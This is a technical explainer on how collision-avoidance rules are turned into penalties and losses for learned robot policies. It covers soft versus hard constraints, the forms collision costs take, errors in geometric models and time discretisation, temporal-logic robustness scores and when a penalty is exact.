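# Penalties and losses for collision avoidance in learned policies

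## Learned policies, safety specifications and soft constraints

A learned policy is a trained function, usually a neural network, that maps what a robot or vehicle observes to its next action or a short planned motion. Such a function does not necessarily avoid collisions, so designers often add a term that grows when the motion breaks a safety rule. They add it either to the training objective or to the procedure that produces motions at run time. The term is usually called a penalty in reinforcement learning and a loss in imitation learning. It lowers the collision rate but does not by itself guarantee a rate of zero, and much research on robot safety concerns how to deal with the remaining collisions.

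For a robot arm, the observations are typically camera images and the arm's own joint positions. In *ActSafeGuard*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) work with policies that also take a plain-language instruction and return an action chunk, a block of motor commands for the next $H$ time steps. The robot carries out some of the chunk, observes again and computes a new one.

*LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) describes classical robotics as a chain of hand-built modules for perception, planning and control that rely on explicit models of the robot and its surroundings. An engineer can write a rule such as "stay 5 cm away from obstacles" into the planner of such a system, but a policy that maps images directly to motor commands has no planner where the rule could go.

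### Two ways to train a policy

*Robot Learning* (Capuano, Pascal and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial for newcomers, starts from reinforcement learning and behavioural cloning, the basic form of imitation learning.

In imitation learning, a person performs the task many times, often by steering the robot remotely, and the policy learns to copy. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, describe the simplest version as ordinary supervised regression from observations to actions. With a dataset $D$ of observations $o$ and expert actions $a$, training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to minimise a loss such as

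$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\,\lVert \pi_\theta(o) - a\rVert^2 .$$

Lecture slides from the University of Washington give the more general form, in which training maximises the log-probability that the policy assigns to the expert's actions. The two forms are equivalent for a policy that outputs a bell curve of fixed width. Imitation is popular because nobody has to design a reward and the robot does not have to learn by making mistakes. It can also require little data. Cadene and colleagues report that ACT, a small imitation model, can perform well after as few as 50 recorded demonstrations.

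The loss above doesn't account for obstacles, so it penalizes a 2 cm error in open space as much as a 2 cm error beside a wine glass. Training on safe demonstrations did not make the policy reliably safe in a test reported in 2026. *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* fine-tuned π0.5, a pretrained model that turns images and instructions into actions, on 150 expert demonstrations of obstacle avoidance. In simulation, the arm then had to move a bottle from left to right without touching a second bottle or the table. Only 78.25% of its steps were safe, and it completed the task in 13 of 30 attempts. The safety rule also included joint-position limits, so not every unsafe step was a collision.

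In reinforcement learning, there need be no expert. The policy acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) explains that the algorithm starts with random actions and must keep trying actions whose results it cannot predict, some of which will be dangerous. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that standard algorithms optimise task performance and do not guarantee that constraints are met, either during training or after deployment. For example, a reward for reaching a cup does not penalise hitting the vase next to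 it unless the designer adds a term for that.

### Generative policies

Suppose half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A network that minimises squared error does best by predicting the average, which goes through the obstacle. Generative policies avoid this by sampling from a learned distribution of motions. They produce each sample by turning random noise into a motion over several steps.

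The diffusion policy of Chi and colleagues begins with $A^K$, a "motion" made of pure random numbers. At each of $K$ steps, a network $\varepsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise in the current motion, given the observation $O$. The procedure subtracts part of that estimate and adds a little fresh randomness:

$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^k - \eta\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\right).$$

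After the last step, $A^0$ is the motion that the robot starts to execute. The constants $\alpha$, $\eta$ and $\sigma$ set the size of each correction and how much randomness remains. Training adds a known amount of noise to an expert's motion and teaches the network to predict that noise. In a block-pushing task where the arm could go round either side of the block, Chi and colleagues found that their policy learned both routes and committed to one in each run. Across 15 tasks, they reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods.

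That was 2023. Many policies since then use flow matching, a close relative, and *Flowing With Purpose* (2026) traces the shift to a model called π0. Flow matching draws a straight line from a noise sample $x_0$ to an expert motion $x_1$,

$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1,$$

and trains a network to predict the velocity along it, $x_1 - x_0$. To produce a motion, the policy starts from noise and takes $N$ small steps in the direction that the network predicts. It generally needs fewer steps than diffusion does, which matters on a robot that has to react. (Diffusion had already become quicker: Chi and colleagues cut 100 steps in training to 10 at run time and got a motion in 0.1 seconds on a consumer graphics card.)

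The intermediate steps also give a designer several chances to push a half-finished motion away from an obstacle before the robot moves.

### From a rule to an added term

A safety specification is a precise statement of what must not happen, such as "no robot link comes within 5 cm of an obstacle". Put together with the task, it makes an optimisation problem: do the task well, subject to never breaking the rule. Brunke and colleagues write it roughly as

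$$\min_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x_k, u_k) \le 0 \ \text{ at every time step } k,$$

where $J$ measures how badly the robot does the task, $x_k$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, $u_k$ is the action, and $c$ is a function that is positive exactly when the state or action breaks the rule. For the 5 cm rule, $c$ could be $0.05 - d(x_k)$, with $d$ the signed distance in metres to the nearest obstacle and 5 cm the margin. This is a hard constraint, a condition that every permitted motion must satisfy.

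Safety and task completion both matter. One variant in the bottle experiment changed only how the sampling started. Its share of safe steps rose to 94.12%, but it completed the task in none of its 30 attempts.

To soften the constraint, Brunke and colleagues let the rule give way by some amount $\epsilon_k \ge 0$, so that it reads $c(x_k,u_k) \le \epsilon_k$, and then charge for $\epsilon_k$ in the objective. For any given motion the cheapest choice is the smallest allowance that will do, which is zero if the motion obeys the rule and $c$ if it does not. In other words, $\epsilon_k = \max(0, c)$. Substituting that back in makes the constraint disappear, and what is left is a sum:

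$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{col}}(\theta), \qquad L_{\text{col}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \max\big(0,\, c(x_k,u_k)\big)\right].$$

$L_{\text{col}}$ is the collision cost and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. In reinforcement learning, the same term is subtracted from the reward, so $r_t$ becomes $r_t - \lambda \max(0, c)$. If a gripper passes 3 cm from a shelf for one time step, then $c = 0.02$, and with $\lambda = 100$ that step adds 2 to the objective, while a step at 5 cm or more adds nothing.

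This is a soft constraint, which penalises breaking the rule but still allows it. A motion at 3 cm, previously forbidden, now incurs a penalty. The optimiser will select that motion whenever the task gain exceeds the penalty, so the soft form only approximates the hard one.

### Three levels of safety

Brunke and colleagues sort methods by how strong an assurance they give.

At Level I, the method encourages the robot to satisfy the constraint. An arm that loses reward whenever a link comes within 5 cm of a shelf is at this level. So are methods that limit only the expected total of $c$ over a whole run, since the average can be acceptable even when individual runs go badly. The survey also places at this level some navigation robots that use a group of neural networks to predict the probability of a collision and a planner to avoid risky routes. They belong here because the predicted probability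 is a learned estimate that nobody has proved correct.

At Level II, the system satisfies the constraint with a stated probability $p$:

$$\Pr\big(c(x_k, u_k) \le 0\big) \ge p .$$

Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, claim a guarantee of this kind for robot arms. Their method computes regions around the arm's current joint configuration that are safe to move in, and masks out actions that would leave them. They tested it with three policies on two kinds of arm, in simulation and on hardware, and report that the results supported the guarantee. The strength of any such guarantee depends on whether $p$ refers to a single time step or a whole run. The formula above applies to each step separately. If $p$ is 0.99 and failures at different steps are independent, a 200-step run has about a 13% chance of having no failures.

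At Level III, the system always satisfies the constraint. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) achieves this for a forbidden region with a flat boundary, such as the space behind a wall. The method defines a buffer zone in front of the boundary and forces the network to be affine (a linear function plus a constant) inside it. Because the network is affine there, it is enough to check the corners of the zone, with an allowance for how far the robot's dynamics depart from linear. If the policy pushes away from the wall strongly enough at every corner, it does so everywhere in the zone, and the robot cannot cross the boundary. The paper demonstrates the method on a simulated arm with seven joints.

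The word "always" applies only if the environment is deterministic, training converges, and the action directly controls the rate at which the robot approaches the boundary. An arm that takes velocity commands meets the last condition, but one that takes acceleration commands does not, because a moving mass cannot stop instantly. Other Level III claims are also conditional. Some methods train a second neural network to certify that states are safe. Such a certificate holds only at the states where it satisfies the required equations, as Bouvier (2024) points out in *Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, and checking every state is infeasible.

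### Why designers choose the soft form

Level I soft constraints are used even though Level III exists, mostly because they fit the way people already train policies. Training a neural network means following the gradient of an objective, and a collision cost with a usable gradient can be added to that objective as another term. In reinforcement learning the cost does not need a gradient, since the algorithm can estimate the effect of an action from sampled outcomes. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) classes safety terms in the reward as easy to add and puts them among the methods that scale best with the number of state variables.

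The soft form also needs no exact model of the robot. A component that corrects unsafe actions has to predict where each action leads, and Bouvier and colleagues object that this requires a precise model of the robot's dynamics, which reinforcement learning usually lacks. A penalty needs only the collision cost of the states the robot reaches, which a simulator can provide.

Sometimes no permitted action exists. Suppose a person reaches across the table and a hand is suddenly 3 cm from the arm. If no action can restore 5 cm of clearance by the next time step, a solver under the hard rule has no solution to return. A policy trained with a penalty still outputs an action, because producing one only requires evaluating the network, and an optimiser with a penalised objective can still rank the bad options. Kushwaha and Biron describe two repairs for hard methods. A backup controller can take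 over, or the allowance $\epsilon$ can be added back in so that the rule becomes soft only when it cannot be met.

Soft constraints still allow some collisions. Where the experiments in their review overlap, Kushwaha and Biron find violation rates of 1–10% for methods that shape the reward and zero or nearly zero for methods that block unsafe actions. They offer this comparison only as guidance, because test conditions differed widely and most of the experiments were small problems, such as balancing a pole or flying a simulated quadrotor in two dimensions. They would reserve soft constraints for training in simulation, for preferences, and for violations that the robot can recover from. They give collisions in autonomous driving as an example of where a constraint should be hard.

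### In training, at run time, or both

Whether a constraint is soft or hard is a separate choice from whether it applies during training or at run time. Ma and colleagues say that training-time methods typically give only probabilistic or average-case assurances, but POLICEd RL builds a hard constraint into training. A designer can also apply a soft constraint at run time by nudging a generative policy's sampling steps with the gradient of a collision cost.

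Building the rule into training lets the policy learn to plan around obstacles and adds no computation when the robot runs. However, it requires retraining, which *VLSA* (2025) considers a serious burden for large models that take images and language. Applying the rule at run time avoids retraining and works on a policy someone else has trained. Safety filters take this approach, checking each proposed action and replacing unsafe ones. But according to Ma and colleagues, the policy has never trained with these corrections and can perform worse when they alter its actions.

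ActSafeGuard shortens any sampling step that would leave the permitted set, and does the same during training so that the network adapts to it. In the experiments, all steps satisfied the constraints. Mean task success rose from 75.25% to 80.25% with π0.5 under fixed position limits, and fell from 83.25% to 82% with Fast-WAM. Constraint satisfaction is guaranteed only when the permitted set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted points stays inside it. Limits on position and speed can define a convex set, but the free space around an obstacle is not convex because the line from one side to the other passes through the obstacle.

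The bottle experiment is closer to the collision problem. A safeguard that passes gradients back to the policy raised the share of safe steps from 78.25% to 100%. Task success went from 13 to 11 out of 30 attempts, too few for the difference to mean much. Computing a motion took 1.345 seconds instead of 0.071. The safeguard also used privileged information from the simulator to determine what was safe, whereas a robot in a real kitchen would have to rely on its own sensing.

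## Turning "do not collide" into a number

A penalty or loss needs a number for how badly each state breaks the rule, and designers can compute it in several ways. If two motions receive the same penalty or loss, the safety term does not favor either one. For example, if the formula leaves out impact speed, that term does not favor a gentle bump over a violent one.

### A yes-or-no cost

The simplest collision cost charges a fixed amount $W$ whenever the robot touches something:

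$$c_{\text{hit}}(x) = \begin{cases} W & \text{if the robot touches an obstacle,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) list a dozen driving papers that use this form. They object that it gives the same penalty for a minor bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed, and no penalty for near misses. One fix they describe multiplies the penalty by $v^2 + 0.5$, where $v$ is the vehicle's speed at collision. With $v$ in metres per second, the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is then 67 times that for one at 1 m/s. But because $v$ is only the vehicle's own speed, a stationary car receives the minimum collision penalty however fast another car hits it.

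The yes-or-no cost has no useful gradient, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the surface, where the cost jumps. If a gripper is 1 cm inside a shelf, moving it 2 mm outwards leaves the cost at $W$. Reinforcement learning and planners that use random sampling can still work with this cost. *PISTO* (Yu, Chang and Chen, 2026) describes a planner that draws random variations of the current motion, gives each one a weight that shrinks exponentially with its cost, and moves to the weighted average. The planner succeeded on 89% of a set of arm-planning problems, against 63% for CHOMP, an older planner that follows gradients. That compares whole planners, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the cost. If every variation collides for the same number of time steps, the collision term weights them all equally, so even a sampling planner can't use it to find which way is out.

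### Signed distance and the hinge

Signed distance gives partial credit for moving in the right direction. A point's signed distance is its distance to the nearest obstacle surface, negative if the point is inside the obstacle. *Trajectory Splitting* (2021) extends this to two solid bodies by using the smallest shift that would bring their surfaces just into contact. Bodies 3 cm apart have a signed distance of 0.03 m, and bodies that overlap by 1 cm have a signed distance of −0.01 m.

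The usual cost is a hinge, which is flat at zero and then rises in a straight line. In *Batch and Incremental Kinodynamic Motion Planning using Dynamic Factor Graphs* (2020), it has the form

$$c_{\text{hinge}}(x) = \begin{cases} \varepsilon - d(x) & \text{if } d(x) \le \varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the signed distance and $\varepsilon$ the margin. This is the same $\max(0, c)$ as in the 5 cm example earlier.

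Inside the margin the gradient is $-\nabla d$, so reducing the cost means moving directly away from the nearest surface. An arm moves by turning its joints, so the optimiser needs the slope with respect to the joint angles $q$. For a link that is clear of the obstacle, this is approximately

$$\nabla_q d \approx n^\top J_p(q),$$

where $p$ is the point on the arm nearest the obstacle, $n$ is the unit vector from the obstacle towards $p$, and the matrix $J_p$ gives the velocity of $p$ when each joint turns. The approximation treats the two nearest points as fixed on their bodies during a small movement.

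Many designers square the hinge. This removes the kink, because the gradient fades to zero at the edge of the margin and grows with depth inside it. *Collision-Free MPC for Legged Robots in Static and Dynamic Scenes* (2021) uses a squared hinge with a margin of 10 cm in simulation and 15 cm on the real robot. A larger margin on hardware makes sense, since a real robot's distance estimates contain errors and it doesn't follow its plan exactly.

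The hinge penalizes near misses, but it doesn't treat contact differently. With a 5 cm margin, the penalty is 0.049 for passing 1 mm from a vase and 0.051 for pressing 1 mm into it. Ten steps at 4 cm add up to 0.1, twice the penalty for one step of touching. A designer who wants to distinguish contact from a near miss has to add a separate penalty for contact. The hinge also ignores speed and treats a moving obstacle as if it were stationary. If a link is more than halfway through a thin wall, the nearest surface is on the far side, so the gradient pushes the link the rest of the way through.

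### Overlap between boxes

Some designers enclose the robot's links and the obstacles in boxes and charge for the volume they share. When the sides of the boxes line up with the coordinate axes, this takes only a few comparisons. If box $A$ runs from $l^A_i$ to $u^A_i$ along axis $i$, and box $B$ from $l^B_i$ to $u^B_i$, then

$$c_{\text{overlap}} = \prod_{i} \max\Big(0,\ \min(u^A_i, u^B_i) - \max(l^A_i, l^B_i)\Big).$$

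The overlap is an area in two dimensions and a volume in three. Its gradient is useful while the boxes partly overlap, but is zero when they are apart or one lies wholly inside the other, because a small movement then leaves the overlap unchanged. The penalty also depends on the size of the obstacle, but not on speed. Pushing 1 cm into a pole 2 cm wide gives a tenth of the penalty for pushing 1 cm into a crate 20 cm wide, though the collision may be just as bad for the arm.

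An overlap cost is zero for a near miss unless the designer enlarges the boxes. Kaplan and Erkent (2026), in *Sum of Costs Diffusion with Dynamic Guidance for Motion Planning*, add five overlap costs with different enlargement and clearance settings to seven costs for the space between poses, so that a contact missed under one setting can be detected under another.

Axis-aligned boxes fit slanted links badly. A link 1 m long and 0.1 m wide, seen from above and turned by 45°, needs a square box 0.78 m on each side. About five-sixths of that box is empty, and the penalty also applies to obstacles in the empty part.

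### Time to collision

A 10 m gap between vehicles may be ample or dangerously small, depending on speed. Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, used the distance-based penalty $e^{-(\delta - \delta_0)}$, where $\delta$ is the distance to another vehicle in the same lane and $\delta_0$ is the minimum safe distance. The penalty equals 1 at the minimum safe distance, which they counted as a collision, and falls to 0.05 three metres further out. At any given distance, the penalty is the same for a car stopped ahead as for one moving away, and a car drifting over from the next lane adds no penalty until it counts as being in the lane.

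Time to collision brings in speed. For two vehicles in line, it is the gap $g$ divided by the closing speed $v_c$, and it is infinite if the gap isn't closing. Abouelazm and colleagues give the cost as a function that applies only below a critical time $t_{\text{crit}}$. If that function is the inverse,

$$c_{\text{TTC}} = \begin{cases} v_c / g & \text{if } g / v_c < t_{\text{crit}},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

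Widening the gap or braking reduces this penalty, so its gradient is useful below the threshold. Some systems instead apply a constant penalty there, which has the same flat slope as the yes-or-no penalty.

The table shows all four costs for a gripper with a front face 10 cm wide as it approaches a broad shelf at 0.5 m/s. The hinge has a 5 cm margin, $W$ is 1, and the critical time is 1 second.

| Gap to shelf | Yes/no | Hinge | Overlap area | Inverse time to collision |
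|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 3 cm | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 16.7 |
| 1 cm inside | 1 | 0.06 | 0.001 m² | undefined |

At a tenth of the speed, the first three costs would not change, but the last would fall to 0 at 30 cm and to 1.7 at 3 cm.

Abouelazm and colleagues prefer time to collision to distance because a short time to collision requires an immediate response, whereas a short distance may be harmless. But the formula assumes constant speeds, so a car 2 m behind a lorry at the same motorway speed has an infinite time to collision until the lorry brakes. It also leaves out severity. One second from impact, the penalty is the same at walking pace as at 100 km/h. They recommend combining a continuous risk term of this kind with a separate penalty for actual collisions, graded by severity and by who or what the vehicle hits.

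### The shape of the robot

Every one of these costs needs a geometric model of the robot, and the model introduces its own errors.

A designer can scatter points over the surface of each link and look up the signed distance at each one. This is fast, but the points can miss a thin rod that hits the link between them. If the points form a square grid 4 cm apart on a flat surface, the center of each square is 2.8 cm from the nearest point, so the true clearance can be up to 2.8 cm less than the smallest distance found at the points. Adding 2.8 cm to the margin covers the error.

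Spheres are popular for arms because the distance from a sphere to an obstacle is the distance from the sphere's centre minus its radius. However, a row of spheres either leaves parts of a cylindrical link uncovered or bulges beyond it. If the link has a radius of 5 cm and the sphere centres are 10 cm apart along its axis, spheres of radius 5 cm barely touch each other. The link then sticks out between them by up to 5 cm, so the program can miss a real contact. To cover the side of the link completely, the radius must be $\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2} \approx 7.1$ cm, and the model then extends 2.1 cm beyond the real link and rules out some safe poses. Halving the spacing reduces the bulge to 0.6 cm but doubles the number of distance queries. The legged-robot planner above used six largely overlapping spheres for the main body and two more for a handle and the cage around its laser scanner.

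A mesh of small triangles follows the real shape most closely. The remaining error is mostly the difference between the mesh and the actual robot, including any cables or tools nobody modelled. Meshes take longer to check, and their gradients are awkward to use because a tiny movement can make the nearest point jump from one edge to another. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *CSSDF-Net* that GJK, a common algorithm for computing distances between convex shapes, is not differentiable. Kaplan and Erkent use boxes to compute the cost and meshes for the final collision check, so the boxes affect which motions the method finds but not which of them pass.

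### Errors of learned distance fields

A neural network can also learn the distance function, which makes gradients easy to get. CSSDF-Net takes a set of joint angles and one obstacle point, and estimates how far the joints would have to turn before the arm touched that point. This distance is in radians and is negative if the arm is already in collision. With many obstacle points, a free pose's distance to collision is the smallest of its distances to the individual points. On a graphics card, computing distances and gradients for 10,000 points took 4.3 milliseconds.

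The errors matter most near zero, where the sign flips between free and colliding. Chen and colleagues trained versions of the network with different losses and tested each on poses within 0.05 radians of the boundary. They measured the share of all poses in that band that were false positives, meaning free poses that the network labelled as collisions.

| Training loss | Boundary false positives | Mean distance error (radians) |
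|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 15.45% | 0.1417 |
| Distance and gradient length | 16.19% | 0.1369 |
| Distance and gradient direction | 11.72% | 0.1231 |
| All three | 8.42% | 0.0754 |

The gradient-length term requires the slope to be 1, as it is for a true distance. By itself it made false positives slightly worse, but it helped when combined with the direction term. Uniform random sampling produced no training poses near the boundary, so Chen and colleagues found the boundary by searching between colliding and free poses. The full sampling scheme reduced the mean error from 0.1256 to 0.0754 radians.

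False positives make a robot too cautious. The dangerous mistakes are collisions labelled as free, and the paper doesn't report how often those occur. The mean error of 0.0754 radians is also larger than the 0.05-radian band, though the mean includes poses far from the boundary. If all of that error fell on one joint, a point half a metre from the joint would move about 4 cm. The training labels came from a sphere model of the robot, so any bulges or gaps in the spheres carry over into the network.

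On a seven-joint arm, planning with the learned field gave a collision risk of 0.561%, compared with 15.066% for the same optimisation without the safety term. Plain sampling had a lower risk, 0.274%, but its paths were nearly twice as long. The paper claims the method strictly guarantees safety, which is hard to reconcile with a risk above zero.

### Gaps between checks

A program usually evaluates the collision cost at separate instants. At 1 m/s with a check every 0.2 seconds, the checked positions are 0.2 m apart. Suppose a fingertip, treated as a point, is checked at 0.2 m and 0.4 m, and a post stands between 0.25 m and 0.35 m. The fingertip passes through the post but is 5 cm clear of it at both checks. The yes-or-no cost and a hinge cost with a 5 cm margin are therefore both zero.

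A 10 cm margin penalizes both positions, but the gradient moves the earlier one back and the later one forward, away from the post, instead of moving the path around it.

The robot's size makes collisions easier to detect. In a head-on pass, checks can miss the post only if their spacing exceeds the thickness of the post plus the length of the robot along the direction of travel. They would catch a half-metre-long mobile base but could still miss a 6 cm link swinging sideways, because the post and link together measure 0.16 m, less than the 0.2 m between checks.

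The obvious remedy is to check more often, though computation grows in proportion to the number of checks. At 1 m/s, a check every 0.1 seconds is enough to catch a head-on pass through this post, but a path that clips a corner spends less time inside and needs finer steps. A margin can also rule out collisions between checks. If the fingertip moves in a straight line, every point on its path is within 0.1 m of a checked position, so a clearance of more than 0.1 m at each check is enough. This only holds if the motion meets the margin, which a soft constraint doesn't ensure.

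Another remedy is to check the swept volume, all the space the robot passes through. Yi, He and colleagues (2026), in *SWAP*, define it as a union of the robot's positions over time:

$$\mathcal{S} = \bigcup_{t=0}^{T} \mathcal{R}(q_t),$$

where $\mathcal{R}(q_t)$ is the space the body occupies at time $t$. They use it to build training data for a humanoid robot, placing obstacles only in space that a recorded motion didn't sweep. If the union includes only poses at separate time steps, the gaps between them return, so the steps have to be small or the program has to fill in the space between.

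The convex hull of two successive poses, the shape a tight elastic sheet would form around both, covers the space between them. *A Differentiable Signed Distance Representation for Continuous Collision Avoidance* notes that the hull is exact for a convex body moving in a straight line, and adds a ball around it to cover the extra space swept when the body turns. This correction is often small. If a gripper 1 m from a joint swings through 0.2 radians, its arc bulges only 5 mm beyond the straight line. Schulman, Ho and colleagues, in *Finding Locally Optimal, Collision-Free Trajectories with Sequential Convex Optimization*, combine a hinge cost with a continuous-time no-collision condition, and report that their planner can then handle thin obstacles reliably. *Conformalized Reachable Sets for Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres* (2024) covers the space an arm occupies during a motion with spheres,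 and replaces the exact calculation with a faster neural network whose guarantee is only probabilistic.

With moving obstacles, a single swept volume for the whole motion is too cautious, because it counts a collision when a person steps into space the arm left two seconds earlier. Using a separate swept volume for each short interval of the motion reduces this error.

Continuous checking can avoid fixed time steps. If the current clearance is 0.3 m, the obstacle is stationary, and no part of the robot moves faster than 1 m/s, then no contact can happen for 0.3 seconds. The program jumps ahead 0.3 seconds, measures the clearance again and repeats. The jumps shrink as the robot nears an obstacle, so the program stops and reports a collision once the clearance falls to a small positive threshold.

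### Rules that extend over time

Some safety rules concern the order of events. For example, "Keep 0.5 m clear of people until the arm has stopped" allows a person to come closer afterwards. A penalty on single states can't express this unless the designer adds a condition for it. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. It combines statements about numbers, such as "clearance is above 0.5 m", with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

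Each rule comes with a robustness score, which is positive if a motion satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. For "always keep 0.5 m clear", the score is the worst clearance minus 0.5:

$$\rho_{\text{always}} = \min_t\,(d_t - 0.5).$$

For the rule with "until", let the arm count as stopped below 0.05 m/s. The definition that Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025), in *STLCG++*, give for "until" then becomes

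$$\rho_{\text{until}} = \max_t\ \min\Big(\min_{\tau \le t}(d_\tau - 0.5),\ \ 0.05 - v_t\Big).$$

In words, it considers each time at which the arm might have stopped, takes the worst clearance value up to then or the speed value at that moment, whichever is lower, and keeps the best result. Consider an arm that stops at step 1, after which a person walks up to it:

| Step | Clearance $d$ (m) | $d - 0.5$ | Speed $v$ (m/s) | $0.05 - v$ |
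|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.05 |

The "always" score is −0.2, the smallest of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. For "until", step 0 gives min(0.4, −0.25) = −0.25, step 1 gives min(0.1, 0.05) = 0.05, and step 2 gives min(−0.2, 0.05) = −0.2. The "until" score is the largest of these, 0.05, which is positive, so the motion satisfies the "until" rule.

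That 0.05 came from the speed condition, so it isn't a clearance. The formula compares metres with metres per second, so the designer has to scale them sensibly. One can use $\max(0, -\rho)$ as the collision cost. Unlike the sum of hinge costs over time, a minimum ignores duration, so a hundred steps at 3 cm score the same as one.

The exact minimum is also awkward for training, because its gradient acts only on the worst step. Designers often replace it with a smooth version, such as

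$$\widetilde{\min}(a_1,\dots,a_m) = -\frac{1}{k}\log\sum_{i=1}^m e^{-k a_i}.$$

*A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020) proves that this smooth score is always too low, by at most $\log(m)/k$. Suppose the person had stopped at 0.7 m, so that the three values were 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The true "always" score is 0.1, but with $k = 5$ the smooth score is −0.02, so a safe motion is scored as a violation. With $k = 20$ the smooth score is 0.09. The advantage of $k = 5$ is that the steps receive 12%, 55% and 33% of the gradient, so training adjusts all of them.

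Another common choice is a weighted average that favours low values, which errs the other way. For the original values of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, weighting each by $e^{-a_i}$ gives a score of 0.04. The score is positive even though the person came 20 cm too close, which breaks the "always" rule.

*Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls a smooth score "sound" if a positive value guarantees that the true score is positive. The logarithmic minimum is sound for a simple "always" rule. "Until" also contains a maximum, and the logarithmic maximum overestimates it, so the score can be positive even when the rule is violated. Gilpin and colleagues pair the logarithmic minimum with a weighted-average maximum. Neither exceeds the true value, so the combined score is sound, though it still rejects some safe motions. Kapoor and colleagues describe the common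 practice in deep learning of raising $k$ during training, so that the score is smooth at first and more accurate by the end.

Soundness holds only at the sampled steps, so any of these formulas can give a positive score to a fingertip that passes through the post between two checks.

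## Why a penalty enforces the rule only approximately

A policy can break a rule even when the collision cost measures that rule correctly, partly because of the size and shape of the penalty. An example with a single clearance shows this.

### Quadratic and exact penalties

Suppose an expert's path passes 0.10 m from an obstacle and the rule demands 0.30 m. The policy has to settle on a clearance $x$. The objective charges for departing from the expert and for falling short of the rule. If the designer squares the shortfall, training minimises

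$$(x-0.10)^2 + w\,\max(0,\;0.30-x)^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x = \frac{0.10 + 0.30\,w}{1+w},$$

which leaves a shortfall of $0.20/(1+w)$. A larger weight makes the shortfall smaller, but no finite weight removes it. If the designer charges $w\max(0,\,0.30-x)$ instead, without the square, the best clearance is $0.10 + w/2$ until that reaches 0.30 m at $w = 0.4$. Beyond that point a larger weight changes nothing.

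| Weight $w$ | Clearance, squared shortfall | Clearance, linear shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.133 m | 0.20 m |
| 0.4 | 0.157 m | 0.30 m |
| 1 | 0.20 m | 0.30 m |
| 9 | 0.28 m | 0.30 m |
| 99 | 0.298 m | 0.30 m |

The slopes at the boundary explain the difference. At 0.30 m, the task term pulls the path back towards the expert with a slope of 0.4. The squared penalty's slope, $2w(0.30-x)$, falls to zero there, so nothing opposes the pull. The linear penalty keeps its full slope $w$ up to the boundary, so it holds the path there once $w$ is at least 0.4.

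In optimisation theory, a penalty is exact if some finite weight gives the same solution as the hard constraint. A linear penalty may be exact at a large enough weight, while a squared one is generally exact only as the weight goes to infinity (Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon, 2026, *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*).

The standard textbook remedy for the squared form is to raise the weight in stages. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes solving a sequence of penalised problems whose solutions converge to a solution of the constrained one, and notes that such methods are rare in network training. Heavy weights also slow training. At $w = 99$, the objective curves 100 times as sharply on the violating side as it would without the penalty. Plain gradient descent then needs a step size below 0.01 to stay stable, so the remaining error in any part of the motion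 that the penalty doesn't affect shrinks by less than 2% per step. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026), which trained image-processing networks, found the squared penalty less stable in preliminary tests and used a linear one.

A designer who prefers the squared hinge for its smoothness can make the penalty demand more clearance than the rule requires. At $w = 4$, demanding 0.35 m gives exactly the required 0.30 m. How much extra to demand depends on how strongly the task loss favors passing closer to the obstacle. If the expert's path had grazed the obstacle, the same settings would give only 0.28 m.

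*A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* (2018) states that the usual linear penalty is exact if a "constraint qualification" holds at every best solution and the penalised objective grows without limit far away. For a single inequality rule, the qualification requires that some small movement from the boundary lower the constraint function at a non-zero rate. Rewriting the rule as $\max(0,\,0.30-x)^2 \le 0$ permits the same clearances but makes that rate zero at the boundary. A linear penalty on the rewritten rule is the same as a squared penalty on the original.

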